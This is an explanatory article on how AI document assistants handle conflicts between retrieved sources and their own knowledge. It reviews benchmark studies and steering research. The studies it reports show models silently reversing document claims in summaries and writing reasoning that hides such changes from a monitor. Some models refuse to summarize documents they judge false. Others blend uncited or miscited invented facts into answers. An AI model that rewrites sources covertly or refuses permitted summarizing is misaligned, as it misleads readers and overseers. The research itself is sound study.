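Suppose a document assistant retrieves a passage that gives the wrong year for an election, but the model learned the right year in training. *Source priority* is the rule that decides whether the model follows the passage or its training. None of the four instructions states such a rule, but "use only the provided sources" sets one in effect, because a model that may answer only from the passage has to repeat the wrong year or decline.

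Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, measured how much the instruction matters. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received questions such as who directed a certain film, along with a sentence that named the wrong director. When the prompt began "Based ONLY on document", the models repeated the wrong name almost every time. When it began "Use your own knowledge", they did so between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. With no instruction, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still followed the sentence in about 98% to 99% of cases. These models follow supplied text by default. A developer who wants the model's knowledge to win has to ask for that, and even then some models will often follow the text.

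### The case for letting the source win

The argument for letting the source win has three premises: the sources are more accurate than the model on these questions, the user wants to know what the sources say, and the model can't determine whether the source or its own knowledge is wrong.

Good evidence supports the premise about accuracy. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), an early benchmark of such conflicts, put 1,294 questions to six models. GPT-4o answered 47% correctly from its own knowledge and 94% when given a correct document. The gap was widest for recent news (9% against 97%) and much narrower for Olympic records (63% against 92%). A company's leave policy is presumably more like recent news, since the model is unlikely to have learned it.

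But documents are sometimes wrong too. In May 2024 Google's AI search summaries advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. Both answers were faithful to the retrieved pages, as Pham Van and Tran recount in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026). One page was a joke in a forum thread and the other a satirical article.

What the user wants depends on the task. A solicitor checking a contract needs its exact wording, including any mistakes. An employee asking about leave wants to know how many days they will get, and an out-of-date handbook may give the wrong number. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models the same conflicting facts in different tasks. Some tasks required the passage's answer and others the model's own. The models did not adapt well to these differences. When told to rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with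 that knowledge and 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its knowledge.

Models can sometimes identify whether the source or their own knowledge is wrong, mostly when the error is large. Wu and colleagues altered the answers in their documents by varying amounts. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document, and the original document gave 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 45 mg when the document was changed to 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when it was changed to 300 mg. Across the benchmark, when a model's own answer had been right, GPT-4o repeated the altered answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%.

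The model's confidence in its own answer can also help decide which should win. Models were less likely to follow a document when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer. Wu and colleagues compared the answers a model gave with and without the document and picked the one with the relatively higher probability. On questions where the document, the model's own answer or both were right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the model also wrongly rejected correct documents about four times as often. Trusting the document is hard to dispute when it is a handbook, because nothing the model learned in training could reveal that 25 days of leave was a misprint.

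### When following the source pays

How much an application gains from following its sources depends on two rates. Let e be the share of questions on which the source is wrong, and m the share that the model alone gets right. If their errors are independent, there are four cases:

| | Model alone is right | Model alone is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source is right | (1 − e)m: no difference | (1 − e)(1 − m): following the source gains |
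| Source is wrong | em: following the source loses | e(1 − m): no difference |

The net gain is

(1 − e)(1 − m) − em = 1 − e − m

so following the source pays when m is below 1 − e, that is, when the model alone is right less often than the source.

If sources are wrong 5% of the time (e = 0.05) and the model alone is right 80% of the time, following the source gains 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 and loses 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, so the application gets 15 more answers right per hundred. With the same sources and a model that alone is right 97% of the time, the gain shrinks to 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0285 and the loss grows to 0.05 × 0.97 = 0.0485, so the application gets two fewer right per hundred.

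In practice, the model's errors and the source's are often dependent. For example, the model may have learned a mistake from the same page that the search retrieves. This doesn't change the net gain. Let d be the share of questions on which both are wrong. Following the source then gains (1 − m) − d and loses e − d, so the net gain is (1 − m) − e whatever d is.

Dependence between the source's errors and the model's does change how often the two disagree, and so how much the application could gain by choosing between them case by case. With e = 0.05, m = 0.80 and independent errors, both are wrong on 1% of questions, so an application that always chose correctly between them would get 99% right. If the model is wrong whenever the source is, that application would get 95% right, no better than always following the source. When both make the same mistake, their answers don't conflict, so the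 application can't use disagreement to detect the error.

The formula assumes the model reads the source correctly and always answers. It also treats every mistake as equally serious, which is a poor assumption for drug doses. A developer can still use it as a first check by measuring both rates on a sample of real questions. The sample should contain only one kind of question, because rates averaged over news and Olympic records would not be accurate for either.

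### A check that made matters worse

A developer worried about wrong documents might ask the model to check each passage before using it. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested six models with a prompt that included this instruction but also gave the passage priority. Of their 3,629 questions about news events, 1,827 covered January 2020 to April 2024, before the models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates at which their training data end), and 1,802 covered November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs.

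For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three news-style passages of similar length. The true passage supported the correct answer, the false passage supported a planted wrong one, and the insufficient passage contained neither. Lai and Huang also had each model answer every question without a passage, to record the model's own knowledge.

The "Baseline" prompt allowed both the passage and the model's knowledge, and asked for whichever answer the model believed when they conflicted. The "Verify" prompt asked the model to check that the passage was sufficient, trustworthy, relevant and consistent, and to decline if it wasn't. But it also made the passage "the primary basis" for the decision, and allowed the model's own knowledge only for detecting obvious contradictions or unsupported claims. These are the results for events before the cutoffs:

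| Model | False passage: gave the planted answer, Baseline | Same, Verify | True passage: answered correctly, Baseline | Same, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |

Every model did worse on both measures. The two that had resisted false passages best, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini, lost most of that resistance. In one example, the question was whom Joe Biden picked to lead the health department in December 2020. o4-mini correctly named Xavier Becerra without a passage and under Baseline, but gave the planted name, Julian Castro, under Verify.

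Much of the damage was on questions the models could already answer. GPT-5.1's rate of adopting planted answers rose by 37 points on questions it had answered correctly without a passage, and by 14 points on the rest. The check probably failed because a false passage can still be fluent, consistent and on topic. Only the model's own knowledge could expose the falsehood, and the prompt had given that knowledge a minor role.

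With true passages, the usual failure was declining, which accounted for 97.5% of the correct answers that GPT-5.1 lost. Sometimes a model declined when given the true passage but accepted the false one for the same question. For example, when asked which caucus Representatives Greene and Gosar tried to form in April 2021, o4-mini declined when the passage correctly named the America First Caucus, but accepted "Freedom First Caucus" from the false passage. GPT-5.1 showed this pattern on 186 of the 958 questions that it had answered correctly with both passages under Baseline. Lai and Huang don't establish why this happens.

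### Events after the knowledge cutoff

The models knew little about the later events, answering only 1% to 10% of the questions correctly without a passage. GPT-5.1 answered 4.6% correctly, compared with 78% for the earlier events. By the formula above, GPT-5.1's own knowledge would be more accurate than the passages only if they were wrong more than 22% of the time for the earlier events, and more than 95% of the time for the later ones.

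Verify had mixed effects here. Adoption of planted answers fell for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (71.6% to 60.9%), Llama 4 Maverick (88.8% to 76.9%) and DeepSeek-V3 (93.4% to 89.0%). It barely changed for GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, staying above 91% for both, and rose for o4-mini (80.5% to 94.2%). Lai and Huang tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet only on later events.

Where models gave the planted answer less often, they mostly declined instead of finding the right answer. Claude stopped giving the planted answer on 247 questions and declined to answer 243 of them. It also became less likely to use true passages, and its accuracy with them fell from 71.6% to 56.0%.

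Lai and Huang compared four prompts on the 902 most recent questions to see whether the check or the priority rule was responsible. The "passage-first" prompt told the model to prefer the passage in a conflict and didn't ask for a check. The "soft" prompt asked it to weigh the passage against its own knowledge and prefer its own knowledge if the passage seemed wrong. The table shows how often each model took the planted answer when given a false passage.

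| Model | Soft | Baseline | Verify | Passage-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 92.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 90.7% | 79.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.5% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.8% | 97.0% |
| o4-mini | 69.0% | 82.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% |

Passage-first brought all five models to about 97%. Verify, which adds a check, was lower for every model, by 17.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick but only 1.8 for o4-mini. The check seems to offer some protection, but whether it outweighs the priority rule depends on the model. The prompts also differ in other wording, so these gaps only roughly measure the effect of each instruction.

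A "Context only" prompt, reported in the appendix, is closest to what document assistants use. It includes all of the four instructions except the one on citations. On all 1,802 later questions, it raised adoption of planted answers from 71.6% under Baseline to 88.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 80.5% to 94.8% for o4-mini. The other four models already adopted about 89% or more under Baseline, and their rates changed by at most 2.2 points. Lai and Huang give no Context only results for the earlier events, so FutureBench doesn't show how often a plain source restriction displaces an answer from the model's own knowledge.

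### Giving the model's knowledge priority

Lai and Huang also tried reversing the priority. Their "Adversarial-Aware" prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to trust its own knowledge in a conflict. For questions about earlier events where a model had been right under Baseline but switched to the planted answer under Verify, the new prompt restored the correct answer on 546 of 552 for GPT-5.1 and 611 of 707 for o4-mini. For the other three models it restored 82.5% to 94.7%. Accuracy on earlier events with true passages stayed within one point of Baseline.

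The prompt helped less where the model had no relevant knowledge of its own. On the 902 recent questions, o4-mini still gave 75.2% of the planted answers, and its accuracy with true passages was 2.5 points below Baseline. The wording would also be risky in a handbook assistant, because a model told to trust its own knowledge might answer with the usual five days of carry-over when the handbook allows three.

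FutureBench has several limits. It presented each passage alone, without a publisher or date, whereas a real assistant might see that one document is newer than another. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and judged the answers, with no human check, though GPT-5.1 agreed with its labels on 92% of a sample of 200. Lai and Huang designated only one comparison as their primary test, Baseline against Verify for o4-mini on later events, and describe the rest as exploratory. The newest model they tested, GPT-5.1, dates from November 2025. The study also measured how models respond to a false passage, but not how often passages are false in practice. Wu and colleagues give the same warning about ClashEval.

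### Reporting the conflict

A model doesn't have to pick a winner. It can give the source's answer, add that its own knowledge differs, and leave the reader to check. Pham Van and Tran argue for this with a short piece of mathematics. Score correct answers +1, wrong ones −1 and declining 0, as before, and let π be the share of sources that are right. Any fixed rule, such as "follow the source", then has an expected score of

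S(π) = π × S(right sources) + (1 − π) × S(wrong sources)

This is a straight line, so a rule that does well when the source is right and badly when it is wrong improves steadily as π rises. A system that knows π can use the best rule for that value, so it always scores at least as well as any single rule.

The GRACE benchmark asks the same question with different sets of facts from Wikidata, a public database, some correct and some altered. With a plain prompt that allowed both sources and the model's own knowledge, Qwen3.5-35B scored 70.5 per hundred questions when the facts were right and −63.9 when they were wrong. Astute RAG, a method that starts from the model's own knowledge, scored 40.1 and −8.4. By these figures, the plain prompt scores higher when more than about 65% of the sources are right, and Astute RAG scores higher below that.

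Pham Van and Tran built a system that gives both the source's answer and the model's own. The model first lists what it knows about the question in short notes, repeating this six times. A small trained program estimates how reliable each note is, partly from how many of the six runs produced it. The model then reads the supplied facts together with the notes and writes an answer in the form "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y." If the application needs a single answer, another program chooses one or declines, using the developer's estimate of π.

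On questions that Qwen could answer closed-book, when the supplied facts were wrong, it got 8.2% right with a prompt that only permitted it to use its own knowledge, and 67.0% right with the separately written notes. FutureBench suggests that a prompt alone can do better than mere permission if it states whether the source or the model's knowledge takes priority, at least with a stronger model such as GPT-5.1.

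When the supplied facts were wrong, the model gave a wrong answer without a warning on 69.2% of questions with the plain prompt and 11.1% with the new system. This slightly overstates the improvement, because the plain prompt asked only for a short answer, which left no room for a warning. Most of the improvement is real, though, since total wrong answers fell to about 22%, roughly half of which came with a stated conflict. With Llama 3.1 8B the drop was smaller, from 26.4% to 14.1%.

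The drawback is that Qwen also reported a conflict on 12.7% of questions where the supplied facts were right. Pham Van and Tran ran no user study, so it isn't known whether readers notice the warnings or learn to ignore them.

The system also needs a model with some knowledge of the subject. On 1,000 yes/no questions about housing law, where Qwen alone was wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 and the plain prompt scored 11.4. Its confidence estimates also transferred poorly. On ClashEval with Llama, the system beat the plain prompt by 11.1 points but assigned an average probability of 49% to answers that were right only 18% of the time.

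Simply asking a model to mention conflicts looks much less effective. Lai and Huang retested o4-mini on 31 questions where it had known the answer but given the planted false one under Verify. They asked it to state what it knew, compare that with the passage and then answer. It gave the planted answer again in 27 cases and never flagged a conflict. In some of its longer replies, it argued for the false claim.

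Models also tend to ignore conflicts between documents. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) split answers into separate claims and counted those that some of the supplied documents supported and others contradicted. A claim that acknowledges both sides is not counted, because each document then supports part of it. On 100 contentious questions, 51.3% of GPT-5.4 mini's claims ignored a conflict under an ordinary prompt, and 50.2% did under the strongest request for balance. With Qwen3-32B, the strongest request raised the figure from 53.9% to 55.8%. An assistant that retrieves both last year's handbook and this year's could therefore easily give one leave allowance without mentioning the other.

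A developer who wants the model to report conflicts with its own knowledge also has to write instructions that allow this. Under a strict ban on outside knowledge, the model may not add that Becerra was Biden's choice, even in a clearly labelled remark. A compromise would be to tell the model to answer from the source but allow it one labelled sentence of disagreement. The model could then disagree openly instead of changing what the source says without telling the reader. Neither Lai and Huang nor Pham Van and Tran tested such an instruction.

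## "Do not use outside knowledge": why the ban is only partly obeyed

Developers ban outside knowledge to stop a model from adding facts to the sources or correcting them. Taken literally, the ban also covers the knowledge a model needs to read the sources, so no model can obey it in full. Models also break the part they could obey. In some experiments, they reported the opposite of what a document said without disclosing the change.

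### Knowledge for reading and knowledge for claims

Suppose a tenancy agreement requires one month's notice in writing, and the tenant asks whether a phone call would do. To answer no, the model has to know what a tenant is, what giving notice means and that a phone call isn't writing. The agreement doesn't explain any of this, so the model has to use what it learned in training, and few people would object to that.

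Suppose the tenant asks whether an email would do. The answer may depend on how the local courts treat email, so a model that simply says yes has added a claim of its own. If it told the tenant to give two months' notice because it had learned that the law requires two, it would be changing a claim in the source. Both answers use knowledge for claims, which adds to the passage or changes it, and not just knowledge for reading, which settles what the passage means. The boundary isn't always sharp, since one could argue that "in writing" plainly includes email.

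A model that followed Google's ban on "common sense" literally couldn't tell the tenant that a phone call isn't writing. Under the same sample clause, the model must also treat any detail missing from the text as "completely untruthful". In the staff-leave example, the passages neither confirm nor rule out a carry-over limit of five days, so the model would have to treat both the statement that the limit is five days and the statement that it isn't as false.

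Google wrote the clause for prompts that are deliberately untrue. In its example, the prompt states that crabs are fictional and have never existed, but the model may revert to its training data and treat them as real. Excluding real-world facts makes sense there. A staff handbook describes the real world, so a ban only needs to cover what goes into the answer, and Google's milder wording, "Do not introduce external information", is closer to that.

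### How the passage competes with stored facts

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each position in the text it keeps an internal state, a long list of numbers that every layer adds to. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier text, including the passage, and a feed-forward network adds information stored during training. Researchers widely regard these networks as the main store of facts. The passage's answer and the remembered answer both contribute to the final state, which determines the probabilities of the next token. Jeripity Venkata describes two ways the model can depart from the passage. The attention heads can fail to retain the passage's content as the model writes, or the feed-forward networks can overwrite it with stored facts.

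Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for where a model selects between the context and its own knowledge. Their prompts contained a false statement such as "The capital of France is London", an instruction either to use only the context or to ignore it, and a question. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on this task, then copied parts of its internal computation from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. Copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer between London and Paris, but London only became a likely answer after layer 24. The middle layers seem to encode which source to follow, and later layers seem to retrieve the answer.

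Most of this choice turned out to lie along a single direction in the state after layer 16. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers, u, and a state h can contain more or less of it. The researchers removed the amount that was there and inserted an amount c of their choosing:

new state = h − (u · h)u + cu

Here u · h is the amount of the pattern in the original state. Although the prompt no longer contained an instruction, the model tended to answer London with c set to 6 and Paris with c set to −6. Minder and colleagues counted a success only if the model gave the right answer at both settings. By that measure, steering worked on 83% of questions, compared with 95% for written instructions. In the ordinary chat version of Llama, which had no training on the task, the same direction worked on 73% of questions, clearly better than written instructions. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B had similar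 directions of their own.

The control was less effective when the model couldn't copy the answer straight from the passage, for example when the passage changed only one step of a calculation. Later research also gives reasons for caution. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes experiments in which a slight change in the conflict switched attention heads from favouring the context to favouring memory, or the reverse. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is not always reliable and works better when the two sets of internal states are clearly separated. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues mathematically that many different directions can produce identical outputs, so a successful one need not be the one the model normally uses.

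### What this means for a prompt

An instruction is one of several influences on this internal choice. Minder and colleagues found that model versions performed better when the two instructions produced clearly different values along the direction (a correlation of 0.908). A developer who uses a model over the internet can write the instruction but can't see or set the value. The value only selects between answers, so the remembered one stays in the network. This is consistent with *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, which found that strict prompts suppressed most, but not quite all, recall.

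*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compares prompt wording with stronger methods on questions whose passages contain several false facts. Given the full passage and no special method, Llama 3.1 8B matched the passage's answer exactly 22.5% of the time. Zhou and colleagues' "Bob's opinion" prompt, combined with an instruction, raised this to 57.3%. A system that removed irrelevant sentences, detected conflicts from the model's internal states and trained the model to attend to them reached 87.7%. But wording that helps with one kind of conflict may do harm with another. On a test with conflicts in the passage's reasoning, the same opinion prompt lowered exact matches from 53.1% to 15.1%.

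When a statement contradicts what the model learned, the model's internal states differ enough for a small classifier to detect the conflict. The detection step relies on this difference. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) traces how the difference emerges across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and reports similar patterns in the larger GPT-OSS-20B. A conflict can therefore be detectable inside the model even when no sign of it appears in the answer.

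Other researchers try to reduce the model's reliance on its own knowledge directly. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, multiply each feed-forward network's contribution by a number that a small trained component chooses for every token. A number below 1 reduces the influence of stored knowledge, and a number above 1 increases it. On standard tests, *SPARK* beat competing methods by at most 3.49%. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) hides names during training so the model learns fewer facts in the first place. Such models still learn some facts from descriptions, and they may do worse than ordinary models when the search finds nothing useful.

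### When a document contradicts the model

If a model has learned that a document's claim is false or offensive, it may change the claim while appearing to report it (a *silent override*). In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail to report such documents as written. They built 940 pairs of documents, identical except for one claim. In one pair, for instance, one document said that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other said that they should sleep on their stomachs. Each document was about 264 words long and presented its claim as the conclusion of a large study by many institutions.

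The task was to summarise the document in one sentence. A summary passed if it reported the claim at full strength, with or without a separate note saying that the claim might be wrong. Weakened claims, corrections, refusals and reversals all failed. A language model did the scoring, and on a sample of 100 it agreed every time with the majority of five human raters about whether a summary passed. The main measure is

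faithfulness gap = pass rate on matching documents − pass rate on conflicting documents

where a matching document agrees with what models learn in training and a conflicting one contradicts it. Because the rest of the document is the same, the gap isolates the effect of the claim.

Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 checkpoints (saved versions of models, some taken partway through training), and all had a positive gap. The table shows some of them, and its last column gives the gap when the prompt asked the model to think step by step before summarising.

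| Model | Passed, matching | Passed, conflicting | Gap (points) | Gap, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 89.9% | 7.2 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 | 40.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.4% | 86.7% | 10.7 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 83.2% | 15.8 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 | 32.1 |

Nearly all the models passed more than 95% of the time on matching documents, so they were able to do the task. Larger models tended to have larger gaps than smaller ones from the same family. The gap nearly vanished for contested topics, such as whether neuroscience can explain consciousness, and was widest for health misinformation, false science and stereotypes. A company's leave policy should therefore be fairly safe from this failure, because the model has no firm figure of its own to use instead. A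 medical leaflet with outdated advice would be more exposed.

The models failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet had the largest gap but rarely reversed a claim. It refused to summarise 19.4% of the conflicting documents, which accounts for more than half of its failures. GPT-4o reversed the claim without signalling the change in 8.2% of cases, and one version of Tulu 3 70B, an open model, did so in 23.9%. A reader can see a refusal and go to the document, but someone who reads a reversed summary believes the document said the opposite of what it did.

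The documents were designed to sound authoritative, which probably made reversals more common. Zahraei and colleagues also tested seven models on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. When asked for a plain summary, the models failed on 37% to 46% of the posts, mostly by softening the claim. Only two of 4,592 responses, including those with reasoning, silently reversed the claim. The softening may be less serious than it sounds, because phrases such as "according to the document" count as weakening a claim under the scoring rules. Rashkin and colleagues use those same words to test whether a source supports a statement.

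### Reasoning before the summary

In these tests, the gap in pass rates between matching and conflicting documents grew for 17 of the 22 checkpoints when the model first worked out what the document claimed. The gap hardly changed for Claude Sonnet, but only because its pass rate collapsed for both kinds of document, to 42.4% for matching ones and 10.3% for conflicting ones. In about two thirds of the conflicting cases, Claude's reasoning treated the document as misinformation or otherwise untrustworthy, and used this as a reason not to report the claim. Claude often described the document as fabricated or satirical instead of summarising it.

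In GPT-4o's most common failure, the summary changed the study's finding while the reasoning discussed the study's structure, so a person monitoring the reasoning would not have noticed the change. Models almost never reasoned their way to a faithful summary and then wrote an unfaithful one.

Asking for reasoning helps in some cases but isn't a dependable fix. It made some failures easier to see, reducing silent reversals from 8.2% to 4.5% for GPT-4o and from 23.9% to 11.1% for the Tulu version. On the Reddit posts, it also reduced the average failure rate from 40.9% to 30.5%.

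### The role of preference training

Developers usually train a chat model to imitate good answers first, then add preference training on pairs of answers, like those in *Context-DPO*. Checkpoints from each stage are public for two open models, Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, so Zahraei and colleagues could see when the gap appeared. For Tulu 3 70B, the gap was 4.2 points after imitation training and 31.2 after preference training. On the safety topics, silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9% of summaries, while hedged summaries rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

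Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data penalise faithful summaries of harmful documents, and that the model generalises from those data. They trained their own models with and without safety data. Removing it cut the gap on safety topics after preference training from 40.4 to 32.9 points, but widened the gap on facts and mathematics from 20.8 to 25.0. Safety training is part of the cause, but most of the gap on safety topics remained without it. The experiments also can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the preferences used in it.

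Reversing the preferences helped more. The researchers repeated the preference stage for Tulu 3 8B with pairs that favoured faithful summaries of conflicting documents, and the gap halved from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not check whether the retrained model had become less safe or less capable in other ways.

They also found a direction in Gemma 3 27B similar to Minder and colleagues'. One end corresponds to words like "according", and the other to "despite" and "unfortunately". Steering along this direction raised the share of faithful summaries from 76% to 93% in a test of 100 documents, but the effect disappeared when the steering was about twice the best strength.

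### An explicit instruction to be faithful

Zahraei and colleagues then tested a version of the ban on 15 of the checkpoints. The prompt told the model to report only what the document states, to add no "knowledge, opinion, or judgment" about whether the claim is true, and to be strictly faithful to the source. These are some of the pass rates on conflicting documents:

| Model | Without the instruction | With it | Change (points) |
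|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 96.1% | +17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6% | 86.8% | +17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.2% | 97.0% | +13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 75.5% | +8.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.0% | 93.5% | +8.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B (imitation stage) | 94.3% | 94.3% | 0.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 73.2% | 68.0% | −5.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.7% | 80.1% | −6.6 |

The median change across the 15 was a gain of 8.8 points. Zahraei and colleagues report that the instruction made five models worse, but the score of one of them, the OLMo checkpoint, did not change. Two of the other four lost about two points or less.

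These few lines of text help some models a lot. In runs without a system prompt, the instruction cut GPT-4o's rate of silent reversals from 8.7% to 0.6%. Tulu 3 8B's rate stayed at about 17%. Claude Sonnet's results depended on the topic. Its pass rate rose from 64.3% to 91.3% on false mathematics, but only from 25.2% to 39.7% on stereotypes and other social claims.

The remaining reversals can be blatant. According to one document, an international study had confirmed that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. The claim is false, and GPT-4o, even with the instruction, wrote that the study had found consistent evidence "refuting" it.

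The ban can backfire, as it did with Gemma 3 12B. Without the instruction, the model passed 86.9% of the time on social claims, partly by reporting the claim and adding a separate disclaimer. The instruction's ban on "knowledge, opinion, or judgment" also covers such disclaimers, so they disappeared and the pass rate fell to 60.6%. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the instruction removed the one behaviour that had let the model be both faithful and honest about its disagreement.

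This can't be the whole explanation. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B added disclaimers to about 60 of its summaries of the 940 conflicting documents. With it, the model produced about 74 fewer passing summaries on social claims alone. Gemma 3 27B used disclaimers even more often without the instruction, yet its pass rate on social claims rose from 82.6% to 93.6% with it. The larger model mostly dropped the disclaimer and still reported the claim, while the smaller one often dropped both. Zahraei and colleagues didn't test an instruction that banned corrections but allowed a separate note.

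### Whether some overrides are desirable

One objection is that some of these documents should not be repeated, since a parent who trusted an accurate summary of the infant-sleep document could put a baby at risk. Zahraei and colleagues agree that a model should intervene when someone asks for advice, such as whether to drink bleach. Their complaint is about requests to report what a document says, which a model can meet while warning the reader in a separate note. If the model covertly rewrites the document, the reader cannot judge the original.

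That reply is convincing about silent reversals. If a tool changed "stomachs" to "backs", someone using it to check health leaflets for dangerous advice would pass a leaflet that should fail. But the reply doesn't justify treating the whole gap as covert rewriting, because refusals and appended corrections also widen it, and the reader can see those.

Reporting and advising are also hard to separate in a document assistant. If a parent asks how a baby should sleep and the prompt tells the model to answer only from a leaflet, the parent wants advice but the developer has asked for a report. The compromise suggested for conflicting sources would serve both, with the model adding one labelled sentence that states its disagreement with the leaflet.

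## Answers that blend the sources with the model's own knowledge

A *blended answer* mixes claims from the sources with claims from the model's own knowledge without marking which is which. Unlike a silent override, it can report the sources correctly and still mislead the reader with what it adds. The five-day carry-over limit in the staff-leave example is one such addition.

### Four forms of blending

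A model most obviously blends in its own knowledge when it fills a gap in the sources, as with the five-day limit. It can also add background that nobody asked for, such as saying that most employers want staff to use their leave within the year.

In the other two forms, the model adds an assumption instead of a separate fact. It may draw a stronger conclusion than the source supports, for example by turning "with a manager's approval" into a plain "yes". Or it may combine two sources into a claim that neither makes. A model given Passages A and B might conclude that someone who takes no leave this year can take 50 days next year. That follows only if the company sets no limit, and neither passage shows whether it does.

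A short answer can contain several of these. Suppose the assistant replies "25 days, of which up to five can be carried over with approval".

| Words | Where they come from | What the reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "25 days" | Passage A | The correct allowance |
| "of which" | Passages A and B, joined | Only this year's 25 days count, although Passage B refers to "unused leave", which might include days left from an earlier year |
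| "up to five" | The model's own knowledge | The company has a limit, and it is five |
| "can be carried over" | Passage B | Carrying leave over is possible, which is correct |
| "with approval" | Passage B, shortened | Someone has to approve, but the answer no longer tells the employee who |

The invented number also changes the meaning of the words around it. A manager's approval is the only condition in Passage B, but the blended answer seems to limit that approval to five days, so an employee with eight days left may never ask their manager about the other three.

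### Why partial coverage leads to blends

A model is most likely to blend the sources with its own knowledge when the sources answer only part of a question. It has no gap to fill if they answer all of it, and it can decline if they answer none of it. With partial coverage, it has to answer and decline in the same reply. Many declining instructions don't cover this case, because they are written only for documents that lack "the answer".

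Mohammadi built a test around such questions. Each of its 30 cases combined a three-part question with reference material that covered one, two or all three parts. Some of the material invited a wrong inference. In one case, it stated that visa holders pay a health surcharge and that their family members have the same entitlement to National Health Service care. It didn't state what the surcharge pays for, but a model could easily conclude that healthcare would be free for the whole family.

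When the prompt supplied the material without saying how to use it, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Both also added an unsupported claim to about a quarter of the parts that the material did cover. Haiku judged all of these answers, including its own. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the stricter judge, the rate on covered parts was 56% for Haiku and 41% for Llama.

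Mohammadi then told the models to answer only from the material and to say so for any part it didn't cover. Gap-filling fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama, or 2% and 9% according to the stricter judge. Llama also began to withhold answers on 7% of the parts it could have answered. The instruction may have worked so well because it applies to each part of the question, but Mohammadi didn't compare it with one about the whole question. The test is small, and one person wrote all the cases.

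A model can give more wrong answers with incomplete sources than with none. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Joren and colleagues that wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones. A plausible explanation is that a relevant passage makes the model more likely to answer, even when the passage lacks the needed fact.

Commercial products also fill gaps in their sources. *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, from the software company CustomGPT.ai, included 18 questions, each asked three times, for which the collected web page did not state the required fact. OpenAI's product answered in 22% of the trials, CustomGPT.ai's own in 17% and Google's in 98%, although the prompts for the OpenAI and Google products included an instruction to decline in such cases. About three fifths of all these answers were correct. Each question asked for a single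 fact, so the test did not measure how often the products mix source material with their own knowledge in one answer.

### Why readers miss the added part

An employee who checks a completely invented answer against the handbook will find nothing that matches it. If they check a blended answer, they will probably start with the 25 days, find the figure in Passage A and trust the rest. The model writes "up to five" in the same confident tone as "25 days", and a citation at the end of the sentence appears to cover both. Citations don't reliably distinguish claims based on the sources from claims made from memory. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports that, in the four larger models tested, 89% to 100% of the claims made from memory carried a citation.

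Additions can also stay close to the subject. In one example from *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o received four facts about the Boeing 717, including that it has two engines and two columns of seats. It repeated them and added that the aircraft can carry up to 117 passengers. A reader would have no reason to suspect that the number came from elsewhere. As the models in this study received more facts, their additions became more similar to the supplied material, which would make them even harder to spot.

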